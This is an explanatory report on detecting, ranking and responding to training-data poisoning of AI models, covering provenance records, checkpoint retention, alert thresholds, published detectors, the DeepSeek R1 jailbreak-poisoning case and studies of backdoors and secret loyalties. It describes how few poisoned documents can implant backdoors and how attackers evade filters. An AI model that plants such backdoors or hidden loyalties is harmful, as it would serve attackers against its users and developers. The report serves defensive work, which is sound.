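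The tools for signing finished models are fairly mature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). NVIDIA has used it to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Dataset signing came later. Google (2025) listed it as a future goal, along with tamper-proof metadata that could automate a significant fraction of incident response. *From Model to Trust*, a SciPy conference talk in July 2025, extended the method to datasets.

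These signatures mainly protect people who download a model. Like a checksum, a signature can detect swapped weights, but it cannot rule out a backdoor. Tan and colleagues note this limit for integrity checks in general.

The last record is a register of derived models. Each entry should give the model's hash, its parent checkpoint's hash, how the team derived it, who owns it and where it is running. The most reliable way to fill in the register is to make registration a condition of access, so that nobody can load the day-49 checkpoint into a distillation job without registering the resulting model. Banerjee and Aarne would also record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, because they are concerned about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's innocuous-looking outputs. The trait passes on only when both models derive from the same base model,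 which is common inside a single company.

Voluntary registers are often incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site. Only 29.6% name a base model and 7.1% declare their training datasets. Some of the rest will have no base model, but many clearly have optional fields left blank. In an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif adds that two common inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Even a compulsory, signed register would not show when an employee copies weights to another machine or collects a model's answers through its chat window, so investigators would have to look for those cases in access logs.

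### What developers record now

In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson describes three situations a company might be in. Davidson worries most that an attacker could plant a secret loyalty in a model capable enough to automate AI research, and that the model could then pass the loyalty to its successors.

| Situation | Audits the trained model | Prevents model swaps | Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way |
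|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan A, investigators can search all of the model's training data. Under Plan B, they can search only the data the company happened to record, so a clean result doesn't rule out poisoning. Under Plan C, they cannot even be sure that the model in use is the one the auditors examined.

Davidson guessed in January 2026, in a piece that Forethought labels a rough research note, that frontier companies were at Plan C. Davidson expects that Plan B will eventually be insufficient, but thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because capable AI could speed up the engineering.

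The other evidence from 2026 is indirect, but it suggests that large developers keep a lot of records and can search them, at least when they know what to look for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a harmless habit, its models' increasing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Staff compared outputs from reinforcement learning with and without the words, and found that the reward signal for that personality favoured outputs with them in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. They then searched the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, and found many more mentions of the creatures.

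This tracing was good, and it covered rewards as well as documents. But "goblin" is unusually easy to search for, and an attacker would not supply such a convenient term. OpenAI also found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training. Its account does not mention tamper-proof storage, which was not needed to find an accidental cause.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a more serious mistake. In about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accidentally let the reward system see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The same error affected two earlier models. Anthropic must have had usable records, because it could name the models and estimate the share of episodes, yet the error went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research guesses that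 inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught it. At a rate of 8%, that many samples would almost certainly include at least one affected episode. Sampling would not help a team find the fictional developer's 400 documents in two billion, so the team would need records it can query.

Public disclosures reveal less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content, but these describe broad categories of data. A company could publish a good summary and still be unable to say which run read a particular vendor's file. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries, while four of the five it could assess met the standard. Anthropic has published one for Claude Opus 5. Enforcement was due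 to begin on August 2, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### How long to keep checkpoints

Engineers who save checkpoints only to guard against hardware failure have little reason to keep old ones. Suppose the fictional developer's software keeps only the last four checkpoints. On day 60, those are from days 35, 42, 49 and 56. The run first read the vendor's shard on day 22, so none of the four can be a known-good checkpoint. If the team needs one, it has to restart training from the beginning.

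| Checkpoints on day 60 | Restart from | Training lost | Cost of repeating it | New end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 35, 42, 49 and 56 | Zero | 60 days | $60 million | Day 150 |
| The same four, plus day 21 | Day 21 | 39 days | $39 million | Day 129 |

One extra file is worth $21 million and three weeks, provided that the lineage record shows no earlier use of suspect data.

Banerjee and Aarne warn that saving the full training state at every step would probably create "major storage bottlenecks", but they don't estimate the cost. A rough calculation suggests that they are right about saving every step, but that the warning doesn't apply to weekly checkpoints. A model with a trillion parameters and 14 bytes of saved state for each would need 14 terabytes per checkpoint. At a deliberately high storage price of $100 per terabyte per month, the 12 weekly checkpoints from a 90-day run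 would cost $16,800 a month, or about $200,000 for a year. If the run takes 500,000 steps, saving all of them would fill 7 million terabytes and cost $700 million a month.

On these figures, keeping every weekly checkpoint for a year is worth the cost if the chance of an incident like this one is more than about 1%. A developer could save money by keeping only every third checkpoint, which in this case would happen to preserve day 21. But if the run had first read the shard on day 20, that rule would have kept no checkpoint from before the run read it.

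The retention period should depend on how long poison might go unnoticed. Four weekly checkpoints cover only the past three to four weeks. OpenAI first clearly saw its goblins in November 2025 but did not retire the personality that produced them until March 2026, even though nobody was trying to hide them.

### Privacy, deletion and expense

The strongest reason not to keep everything is that training data includes people's conversations with chatbots and other personal information. A complete archive would attract thieves and could conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right to have their data erased in some circumstances.

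A developer can meet much of this objection by keeping the records separately from the text. After deleting a document, it can retain the hash, the source and the steps at which a run read it. Investigators could still establish that the run used the document and recognise a copy if someone else supplied one, but they could no longer read the document or test its effect. A hash can still reveal personal data, because anyone can identify a hashed phone number by hashing every possible number. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this.

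Old checkpoints are harder to deal with because they may have been trained on documents that the company has since deleted. The company's lawyers should determine before an incident whether a duty to delete the documents extends to the weights. Each checkpoint should have an expiry date and a short list of people who can open it.

In the joint guidance, the agencies accept that a developer may need to remove older material even from an append-only database. They also write that "suspicious data should not be stored", and that a downloader should discard anything that fails a hash check. Because this advice is about what to let into a training dataset, a developer can reasonably follow it by keeping suspicious files out of the pipeline and putting a copy in a locked quarantine store. Following it literally would destroy the evidence of an attack. For a failed download, the log should at least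 keep the address, the time and both hashes.

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures impose "significant productivity taxes" and that the friction discourages companies from adopting them, but the costs vary widely. Manifests, read logs, a register of derived models and a year of weekly checkpoints would cost the fictional developer less to store than a single day of training, though engineers would also have to build and maintain the system. Those records would help a lot in tracing poison from a vendor or the open web, but they offer much weaker protection against an employee who runs the training job and can edit what it logs. A developer most worried about such an employee would have to pay for separate custody of the logs, a second approver for every change to the data and, if the method works at scale, the kind of replay that Liu and Sharma propose.

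## When an anomaly becomes a suspected incident

A training pipeline with good records produces many alerts, most with ordinary causes. Someone has to decide which ones to treat as possible attacks, usually long before anyone can prove that an attack occurred.

### Events, adverse events and incidents

In the NIST guide, Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. A data loader opening a shard is also an event. An adverse event is one with negative consequences, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts. The guide covers only adverse events that could harm cybersecurity. A shard whose hash no longer matches its manifest would be one of these, even if the cause turns out to be a failing disk.

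The legal definition of an incident covers violations of an organisation's security policies as well as unauthorised threats to a system or its information. An employee who edits a training data shard without the required approval has therefore caused an incident, even if no model trains on the edited data.

Under the guide, a team should analyse an adverse event before deciding whether it is an incident. For suspected poisoning, this analysis can take weeks. During that time, the fictional developer keeps paying for a model it may have to discard, and other teams may derive new models from it. Nelson and colleagues warn that the signs of an attack may be more obvious later, when its impact may also be much larger.

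A poisoning playbook needs a "suspected incident" state between "adverse event" and "incident". Without one, the team must either wait for proof or announce an attack it cannot demonstrate. The organisation declares a suspected incident when evidence of poisoning passes a set threshold, before anyone has confirmed poisoning. The severity tier then determines the scale of the response. The state ends when investigators confirm poisoning or find an innocent explanation that accounts for all the evidence.

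### Six signals and their innocent explanations

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a signal. It is the probability of seeing the signal if the data contains poison, divided by the probability of seeing it if the data is clean. A signal with a ratio of 1 is equally likely in both cases, so it provides no evidence for or against poisoning.

A failed hash check is strong evidence that a file has changed, but weaker evidence of an attack. Disks corrupt files, transfers stop halfway, and engineers fix formatting errors and forget to update the manifest. A reviewer can check for most of these causes in minutes by comparing the file with a second copy. Disk faults leave garbled bytes, so if the comparison shows a fluent new paragraph, someone must have written it.

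A write to the training data by a compromised account is the strongest of the six signals, if the reviewer can confirm both the compromise and the write. Security software often raises false alarms when an engineer is travelling or a scheduled job runs at an odd hour. Even if an intruder did take over the account, its owner may have made the change beforehand, so the reviewer needs to combine the login records and the data log into one timeline.

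When a vendor reports a breach, the developer learns that an intruder may have been able to alter its data. Many intruders only want to steal data, and read access does not always include write access. The developer should ask the vendor whether the intruder could change the files the vendor delivered, between which dates, and whether the vendor kept its own hashes of those files.

Statistical outliers are weak evidence of poisoning. Poetry, legal boilerplate, rare languages and computer code all look unusual beside ordinary web text, and a new crawler setting can suddenly change the make-up of a dataset. A clean scan isn't very reassuring either. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) notes that screening tools struggle with poisoned samples that attackers have designed to look valid.

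Odd model behaviour has many possible causes, including bugs in the evaluation, ordinary bad data and badly designed rewards, which caused OpenAI's goblins. It is stronger evidence of poisoning when it is specific. If a model misbehaves only after one peculiar phrase, and that phrase appears in documents from a single source, the link is unlikely to be chance. Confirming this requires testing the trained model during the investigation.

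Reports from outsiders vary the most in quality. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving third parties a way to report possible incidents and taking their reports seriously. The person reporting may have seen an ordinary mistake or a prompt injection rather than poisoning, or may want publicity. A report is much more useful if it includes a web address, a date or an exact passage, because staff can look for these in the lineage record.

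### How much one alert is worth

Suppose one shard in 2,000 contains poison, and a scanner catches 90% of poisoned shards and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a dataset of 2,000 shards, it will flag on average about 20 clean shards and 0.9 poisoned ones. A flagged shard therefore has about a 4% chance (0.9/20.9) of containing poison.

The same calculation is easier to extend when written as odds:

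odds after the signals = odds before × likelihood ratio of each signal

Before the scan, the odds of poisoning are 1 to 1,999. The scanner's likelihood ratio is its 90% detection rate divided by its 1% false positive rate, or 90, so a flag raises the odds to 90 to 1,999, a probability of about 4%. If a second, independent signal has a likelihood ratio of 50, the odds rise to 4,500 to 1,999, a probability of about 69%.

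The second signal could be a breach notice from the vendor. If vendors send notices in 10% of cases where a shard contains poison and in 0.2% of cases where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 50. A notice would then be strong evidence of poisoning, even though most attacks never produce one.

The base rate of one in 2,000 is an assumption, and probably a high one. If every shard independently had that chance of being poisoned, about 63% of datasets with 2,000 shards would contain poison. With a base rate of one in 200,000, the same two signals would give only a 2.2% probability of poisoning. The playbook should state the base rate it assumes, and the reviewer should repeat the calculation with a much lower one before relying on the answer.

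### What published detectors achieve

A detector with a guarantee would make much of this unnecessary. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a certain class of attack always leaves a detectable statistical trace. The test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on the dataset in question. Each model produces a set of plausible labels for an input, such as a photograph, and the test flags the input if the two sets have no label in common. If the two datasets were independent and nobody had tampered with either, the test would flag an input less than 10% of the time at a threshold of 5% (1 − 0.95² = 9.75%).

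The guarantee follows largely from the definition of an effective attack. An attack is effective on an input if the attacker's label is the only plausible one under the poisoned model and is not plausible under the clean model. The two models' sets of plausible labels therefore cannot overlap, so the test will always flag the input.

The proof therefore applies to successful attacks on data with a finite set of labels, when the defender already has some clean data. It excludes attacks on the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, and the formal definition leaves out attacks that add new items instead of altering existing ones. Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data the test needs. To use it, a pre-training team would have to train a second large model on text it already knew to be clean, and a team with that much clean text would have little need for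 the suspect data.

The method was tested on 500 poisoned and 500 clean small images that had been kept out of training. When 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, was poisoned, the method missed 1.4% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. It did worse with less poison. When 0.01% of a set of traffic sign images was poisoned, the attack still succeeded 88% of the time, but the method missed 27.5% of the poisoned images. It also worked fairly well against Witches' Brew, an attack that makes tiny changes to several images so that the model misclassifies a different one. In that test, it missed 9% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

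Other detectors offer no guarantee but work on data closer to what large developers use. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-text training data. The filter caught at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 datasets. Three other filters caught averages of 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on the same datasets, and their performance varied a lot between attacks. A detector's published catch rate may therefore not hold for an attack it hasn't been tested on.

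*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests a method for models that summarise text. The method estimates how strongly each training example influenced the model, then checks the meaning of the most influential ones. With 10% of the examples poisoned, it caught more than 86% of the poisoned examples, and more than 88% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The second figure depends heavily on how common poisoned examples are. It implies a likelihood ratio of about 66, so if only one example in 2,000 were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, about 3% of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

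*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent designed to catch customers who misuse a company's fine-tuning service. The agent inspects the fine-tuning dataset and the model before and after training on it. It detected about 50% of malicious jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. According to the paper, that detection rate is too low for production because attackers could still often evade the agent, but agents that can also examine a model's internal workings should do better.

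| Detector | What it judges | Caught | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flag is right, at one in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esfandiari and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoned | An image | 98.6% | 1.6% | 62 | 3.0% |
| *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* | A summarisation example | 86% | About 1.3% | 66 | 3.2% |
| *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* | A fine-tuning job | 50% | 1% | 50 | 2.4% |

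The last two columns, and the false-alarm rate for *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, are calculated from the published results. All three detectors in the table have a lower likelihood ratio than the imaginary scanner. They are still useful for deciding what a person should look at first, but a single flag from any of them doesn't justify declaring a suspected incident.

Small tests can also make a detector look better than it is. Esfandiari and colleagues recorded no false alarms in some of their traffic-sign tests. But zero false alarms among 500 clean images is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.6%, which would mean 12 million false alarms in the fictional developer's two billion documents.

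### A rule for declaring a suspected incident

The threshold should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that a needless declaration costs the fictional developer $1 million in staff time and delayed work, while failing to declare a real case wastes another week of training, which costs $7 million. If *p* is the probability of poisoning, declaring has the lower expected cost when 7*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 12.5%. The threshold would be lower if the model were already in use, because a poisoned model could then do harm outside the company.

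At a base rate of one in 2,000, the signals need a combined likelihood ratio of about 286 to reach 12.5%. A flag from the imaginary scanner falls well short, and a flag plus the breach notice passes easily. But some evidence is so direct that the team shouldn't have to agree on a base rate before acting. The developer should declare a suspected incident if either of these conditions holds:

- Records show an unapproved change to training data, labels or reward signals, and a reviewer has not found an innocent explanation within 24 hours.
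- Two or more signals with separate causes point to the same data, and together they put the probability of poisoning above 12.5%.

The first condition covers a single strong signal. Suppose one in five poisoned shards fails its hash check because it was altered after delivery, while one in 10,000 clean shards fails because of a fault. The likelihood ratio is then 2,000, and a failed hash alone raises the probability of poisoning to about 50%. A rule that always required two signals would ignore that failure, even though an insider who edits a single shard may leave no other trace. The 24 hours allow time to fetch the second copy and compare it with the first. The reviewer closes the case if the difference is garbled bytes, but if it is readable text that nobody approved, the developer declares an incident, even if the base rate is lower.

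The deadline also keeps a reviewer who is waiting for a vendor's reply from leaving a case open for weeks, so the fictional developer loses at most about a day of training to the delay.

The second condition fails if the team treats related signals as independent. Suppose the developer runs another scanner, also with a likelihood ratio of 90, and it flags the same shard. Multiplying the two ratios would put the probability of poisoning at 80%. But if both scanners react to unusual vocabulary, then among shards the first has flagged, the second might flag 95% of the poisoned ones and 80% of the clean ones. Its likelihood ratio would then be only about 1.2, and the true probability would be 5%. The team should therefore count two signals as one if a single innocent cause, such as a disk fault, an odd document format or a blog post, could have produced both.

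A breach notice needs different handling because it applies to everything the vendor delivered. On its own, the notice raises the probability that any given shard is poisoned to only 2.4%, but the probability that at least one of the vendor's shards is poisoned may be much higher. The reviewer should apply the threshold to the vendor's deliveries as a whole, using a base rate for vendors rather than for shards.

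On day 60, the fictional developer meets the first condition unless somebody can explain the 400 altered documents. The vendor has a day to prove that its own staff made the changes to correct errors. If it cannot, the developer should declare a suspected incident without waiting to learn whether the model has changed.

### How suspicion arose in documented cases

Few cases are public, and people often describe them more confidently than the evidence allows. The best-known case involves R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), in *Poison in the Pipeline*, report that a one-sentence prompt made R1 ignore its safety restrictions. The prompt mentioned Pliny, who publishes a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's restrictions) on the code-sharing site GitHub. It worked without a live internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded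 that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the collection.

That prompt raised suspicion in January 2025. In July 2024, a participant in an online discussion had predicted that planted text would take about six months to affect a model, and the post presents the case as confirming that prediction. But the post does not give the date when DeepSeek collected the files, so the six-month figure is a forecast rather than a measured delay.

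The evidence for poisoning is weak. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator describe no control test, such as trying the same prompt with an invented name. They did not search the training data, and they cite no confirmation from DeepSeek. R1 also seems to have been easy to jailbreak. A few days before the post appeared, Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that every attempt in a separate test had worked. If nearly any jailbreak succeeds, one more success is about as likely without poisoning as with it.

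Pliny claimed a similar success that winter against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, this time through the model's search tool. A threat researcher told The Stack that it was indirect prompt injection, although it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same files. Qwen is a different model, so this does not settle what happened with R1, where poisoning remains plausible but unproven. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless describe the R1 case as a successful backdoor. They cite only the original post, so a reviewer who counted their report as a second signal would be counting the same evidence twice.

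Mercor supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On April 2, 2026, Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a security breach. In March, attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source software library, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, a spokesman confirmed in a report carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

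The Mercor breach is well established, but the reported concern was that the attackers had exposed personal data and the AI companies' training methods. The reports do not suggest that anyone altered training data, so the breach is an example of a signal rather than a case of poisoning. Meta's pause shows that a large developer will act on a breach notice before it knows the full extent of the damage. Mercor's other customers could have responded to the same notice by checking the data Mercor had delivered against earlier hashes, if they had kept any.

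Attackers sometimes announce their plans. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to faulty training data where AI companies' crawlers would find them. The data includes code with deliberate errors, and the organisers say they want to damage AI systems. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on the project within about a week of its launch and could not say how many sites would take part or whether AI companies would filter the data out. For a developer, the announcement is a reason to assume that poisoning is more common in web data and to search its crawl for the published links.

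AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers had got the search engine DuckDuckGo to repeat a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story appeared in an AI-written summary of search results, which could have drawn directly on the group's posts without any model having trained on them. A developer that receives a similar report should first repeat the question with search switched off. If the false answer disappears, the team should look at the search results before it spends weeks going through its training data.

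## How to rank severity

Once the fictional developer declares a suspected incident, its staff will probably disagree about how serious it is. Engineers on the training run will point out that idle machines cost $1 million a day, while security staff will want to search everything the vendor has ever delivered. A severity tier settles much of this in advance by fixing how quickly people must start work, who has authority to act and how far the search must reach. The company writes the criteria for each tier before an incident, when no one has a particular training run to defend.

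In NIST's incident response guide, Nelson and colleagues write that assessing an incident's risk and prioritising the incident are perhaps the most critical decisions in a response. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, because resources are limited. They distinguish escalation, which gives an incident more resources or time, from elevation, which involves more senior managers. Each severity tier should specify both, because a team with enough engineers may still lack anyone with the authority to withdraw a product.

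### Why the share of poisoned data is a poor measure

The fictional developer's 400 altered documents make up 0.00002% of its two billion. Experiments suggest it would be a mistake to rank the incident low because of that small share.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were generally trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 randomly placed poisoned documents, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The team measured the effect by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did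 not work.

Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both. In fine-tuning, when Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, an 8-billion-parameter model still learned a backdoor from about the same number of poisoned examples.

The fictional developer has found more altered documents than it took to backdoor any of these models, but that doesn't show that its own model has a backdoor. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Their largest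 model was also small compared with those of leading developers. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size, which goes beyond what the experiments covered.

Other research gives little reason to think that size protects a model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning 24 models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same training. The trend was statistically significant for answering dangerous questions and for political bias, but not for a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code (p = 0.13). The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. The lowest non-zero poisoning rate tested was 0.5%, far above what an outsider could expect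 to achieve in a pre-training dataset.

In 2026, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent runs a script that the attacker controls on the user's machine. When they cut the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 2,500 in a dataset of fixed size, the proportion of test prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts fell from 20% to 1.4%. This suggests that 250 documents may be far too few for some behaviours. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the dataset. Even 1.4% could be serious, because an attacker may need to get into only one machine.

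Much smaller amounts of poisoned data can matter in fine-tuning. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 study by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a classifier that screens for harmful content.

The number of poisoned documents is therefore a better guide than their share, but it doesn't provide a safe minimum either. The number needed for an attack to succeed depends on the behaviour and the training stage, and investigators may have found only some of the documents the attacker planted. The incident record should include the count, but a low count should not lower the severity tier.

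### Sabotage, subversion and how much data they need

In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by what they do to the model. Model sabotage makes a model less capable or more expensive to run. In model subversion, which includes systematic bias, backdoors and secret loyalties, the attacker trains the model to advance the attacker's interests.

Subversion should usually rank above sabotage because performance tests are less likely to reveal it. But sabotage can be severe if the model is already used for important work. A model that has become worse at reading medical scans could harm patients before anyone reruns the tests.

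Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, but expect terrorist groups to manage only crude attacks, such as poisoning public data. They largely discount criminals who want money, since ransomware and stolen model weights pay better. On the first day, a responder seldom knows who the attacker is but may know how the data arrived. The tier should therefore depend more on the access the attack required than on a guess about who carried it out.

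Joe Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a secret loyalty probably requires more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. A backdoored model only has to learn that a certain input calls for a certain output, while a secretly loyal model has to pursue someone's interests in situations the training data never covered. If Kwon is right, a small amount of poisoned data is less likely to have produced a secret loyalty than a simple backdoor, and filters have more chances to catch an attempt to instill a loyalty.

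A commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that the poison may only have to connect a cue to information the model already has, including who the major governments and companies are, what they want and how a disloyal employee behaves. The commenter cited an experiment in which a model fine-tuned on harmless-looking biographical details took on the persona of Adolf Hitler when a prompt asked for a particular format. Kwon accepted that the model would not need to learn the facts, but maintained that making it pursue the goal would be harder, though how much harder is unknown.

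Experiments by Lamerton and Roger give Kwon some support. A backdoor with a fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples. A narrow secret loyalty took longer to learn and appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that should have activated it. They then added clean conversations to dilute the poisoned data from 12.5% of the training set to 3.1%, while keeping the model's exposure to it roughly constant. The loyalty still activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of cases, which is further evidence against ranking severity by the share of data that is poisoned.

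These results concern a narrow loyalty in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and they don't establish a minimum amount of data. Kwon also notes that an attacker might avoid the problem by altering the written principles used to train a model's general behaviour, because developers write these to apply broadly. A responder can reasonably treat a backdoor as the more likely result of 400 altered documents. If someone has changed a reward signal or a set of training principles, a responder can learn very little about severity from the amount of altered text.

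### An illustrative four-tier scale

Nelson and colleagues give six examples of factors for ranking incidents, including the importance of the affected asset, the type of attacker, the stage the attack has reached and how easily the organisation can recover. The scale below adapts these to models and also considers whether the affected model helps to build others, which has no equivalent on their list. Kwon explains that this matters for secret loyalties because the model an attacker compromises today probably won't be the one in use when the stakes are highest, so the loyalty has to pass to its successors.

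The levels are illustrative and do not come from any standard. For each dimension, the team scores every affected model, including derived models, from 1 to 4 and uses the highest score.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's likely aim and access | An outsider degrading models through public data | An outsider planting a bias or backdoor through public data | Someone able to alter a vendor's files | An insider, or an intruder with an insider's access |
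| Training stage reached | No run has read the data | An unfinished run has read it | A finished or derived model has learned from it | Several generations of models have learned from it |
| Use | None | Inside the company | By customers | In essential services |
| What the model can do in that use | Nothing yet | Write text or code that people check | Act on computers with limited permissions | Act with broad permissions, or where mistakes endanger lives |
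| Role in building other models | None | Suggests data or code that people check | Other models train on its outputs | Writes training code, grades outputs or monitors other models with little human review |
| Reversing the harm | Delete the data | Return to a known-good checkpoint | Retrain or recall a finished model | Some harm is permanent |

The tier is the second-highest of the six scores. The highest score alone may only reflect the company's business, such as having customers who run hospitals, whereas two high scores are more likely to indicate that an attacker has a route to causing serious harm. This rule is a judgement, and a developer may find after a few drills that it needs different levels.

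Each tier then commits the company to a response:

| Tier | Work starts within | Who has authority | What the team examines in detail | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One working day | Data team lead | The suspect data | One week |
| 2 | Four hours | Head of security | Also every run that read it | Two days |
| 3 | One hour | Executive responsible for models | Also every derived model | One day |
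| 4 | 15 minutes | Chief executive or a named deputy | Also everything else the attacker could have altered | 12 hours |

If staff cannot look up which training runs used the suspect data and which models those runs produced, they have to assume the worst plausible case, which will often mean a higher severity tier and a more expensive response.

### Comparison with published scales

The US government ranks cyber incidents with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list its eight attributes, which include the effect on services, the type of information affected, the attacker, where in the network the activity occurred and how hard recovery will be. According to *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, the system calculates a weighted average of the attributes, between 0 and 100. The score corresponds to one of seven priority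 levels, from "Baseline – Negligible" to "Emergency", which means an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or people's lives.

Like the four-tier scale, the US system covers recovery and the attacker's identity, but it has no attribute for an affected system that helps to build its own replacement. A training cluster also doesn't fit neatly into any of its seven network locations, which run from the outer edge of a business network to safety equipment such as fire suppression. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, recommends in the notes to its *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* that organisations adapt the options and values to their own needs, so a developer could add the missing attributes.

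Averaging the scores is a more serious problem. Suppose an incident scores 4 for the attacker's access, 4 for the model's role in building other models, 3 on three other dimensions and 2 for customer use. With equal weights the average is about 3.2, which rounds down to Tier 3, even though an insider has tampered with a model that builds its own successors. The average is lower because customers are not using the model yet. Using the second-highest score instead gives Tier 4. Different weights could fix this case, but any average lets a low score offset a high one.

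The lowest US severity level includes "unsubstantiated" events. That makes sense for an agency sorting reports from across the country, many of which will turn out to be nothing. It would be a bad rule for a company that suspects poisoning, because proof may take weeks to find.

Other parts of the US approach suit poisoning better. CISA requires federal civilian agencies to report an incident within an hour of identifying it, using their best estimates, and to send updates later. It moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process so that the first report would arrive sooner. A developer can likewise rank a suspected incident using best estimates, before knowing its cause, and update the ranking later.

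The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre uses a simpler five-point scale, based on how many organisations lost at least £1,000 and their total losses (IT Brew, 2025). These measures help to compare disasters after they happen, but a backdoored model might score nothing until the attacker used the trigger.

### Ranking under uncertainty

The developer decides whether to declare a suspected incident based on how likely it is that the poisoning is real. The severity tier should then reflect the consequences if the suspicion is correct. Lowering the tier because the team is unsure would count the same doubt twice.

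The team should rank each incident by its worst plausible case. Someone has to write down how the attacker got access, which model learned from the data and what that model could then do. Each step must fit the evidence so far. The effect on the model must also be one that researchers have produced in a comparable model or that the team has a specific reason to expect.

For the fictional developer's 400 documents, a backdoor passes this test, but a model that schemes for a foreign government in every conversation currently does not. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a loyalty in which the model judges when to act or what to do. The answer may change, so a developer should check this rule against new research at least every few months.

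The team should also score what the attacker could have reached, not just the tampering it has found. An employee caught editing one unread shard may have edited others that a training run has already read. The score for the training stage should not be 1 until someone has checked that employee's other changes.

The response table gives a review time for each tier. A review is also due whenever someone wants to put an affected model to a new use, because a model that is harmless on a test machine may do harm once it can send email. If a review brings no new evidence, the tier stays the same. Otherwise, people could lower an incident's tier simply because they had got used to it.

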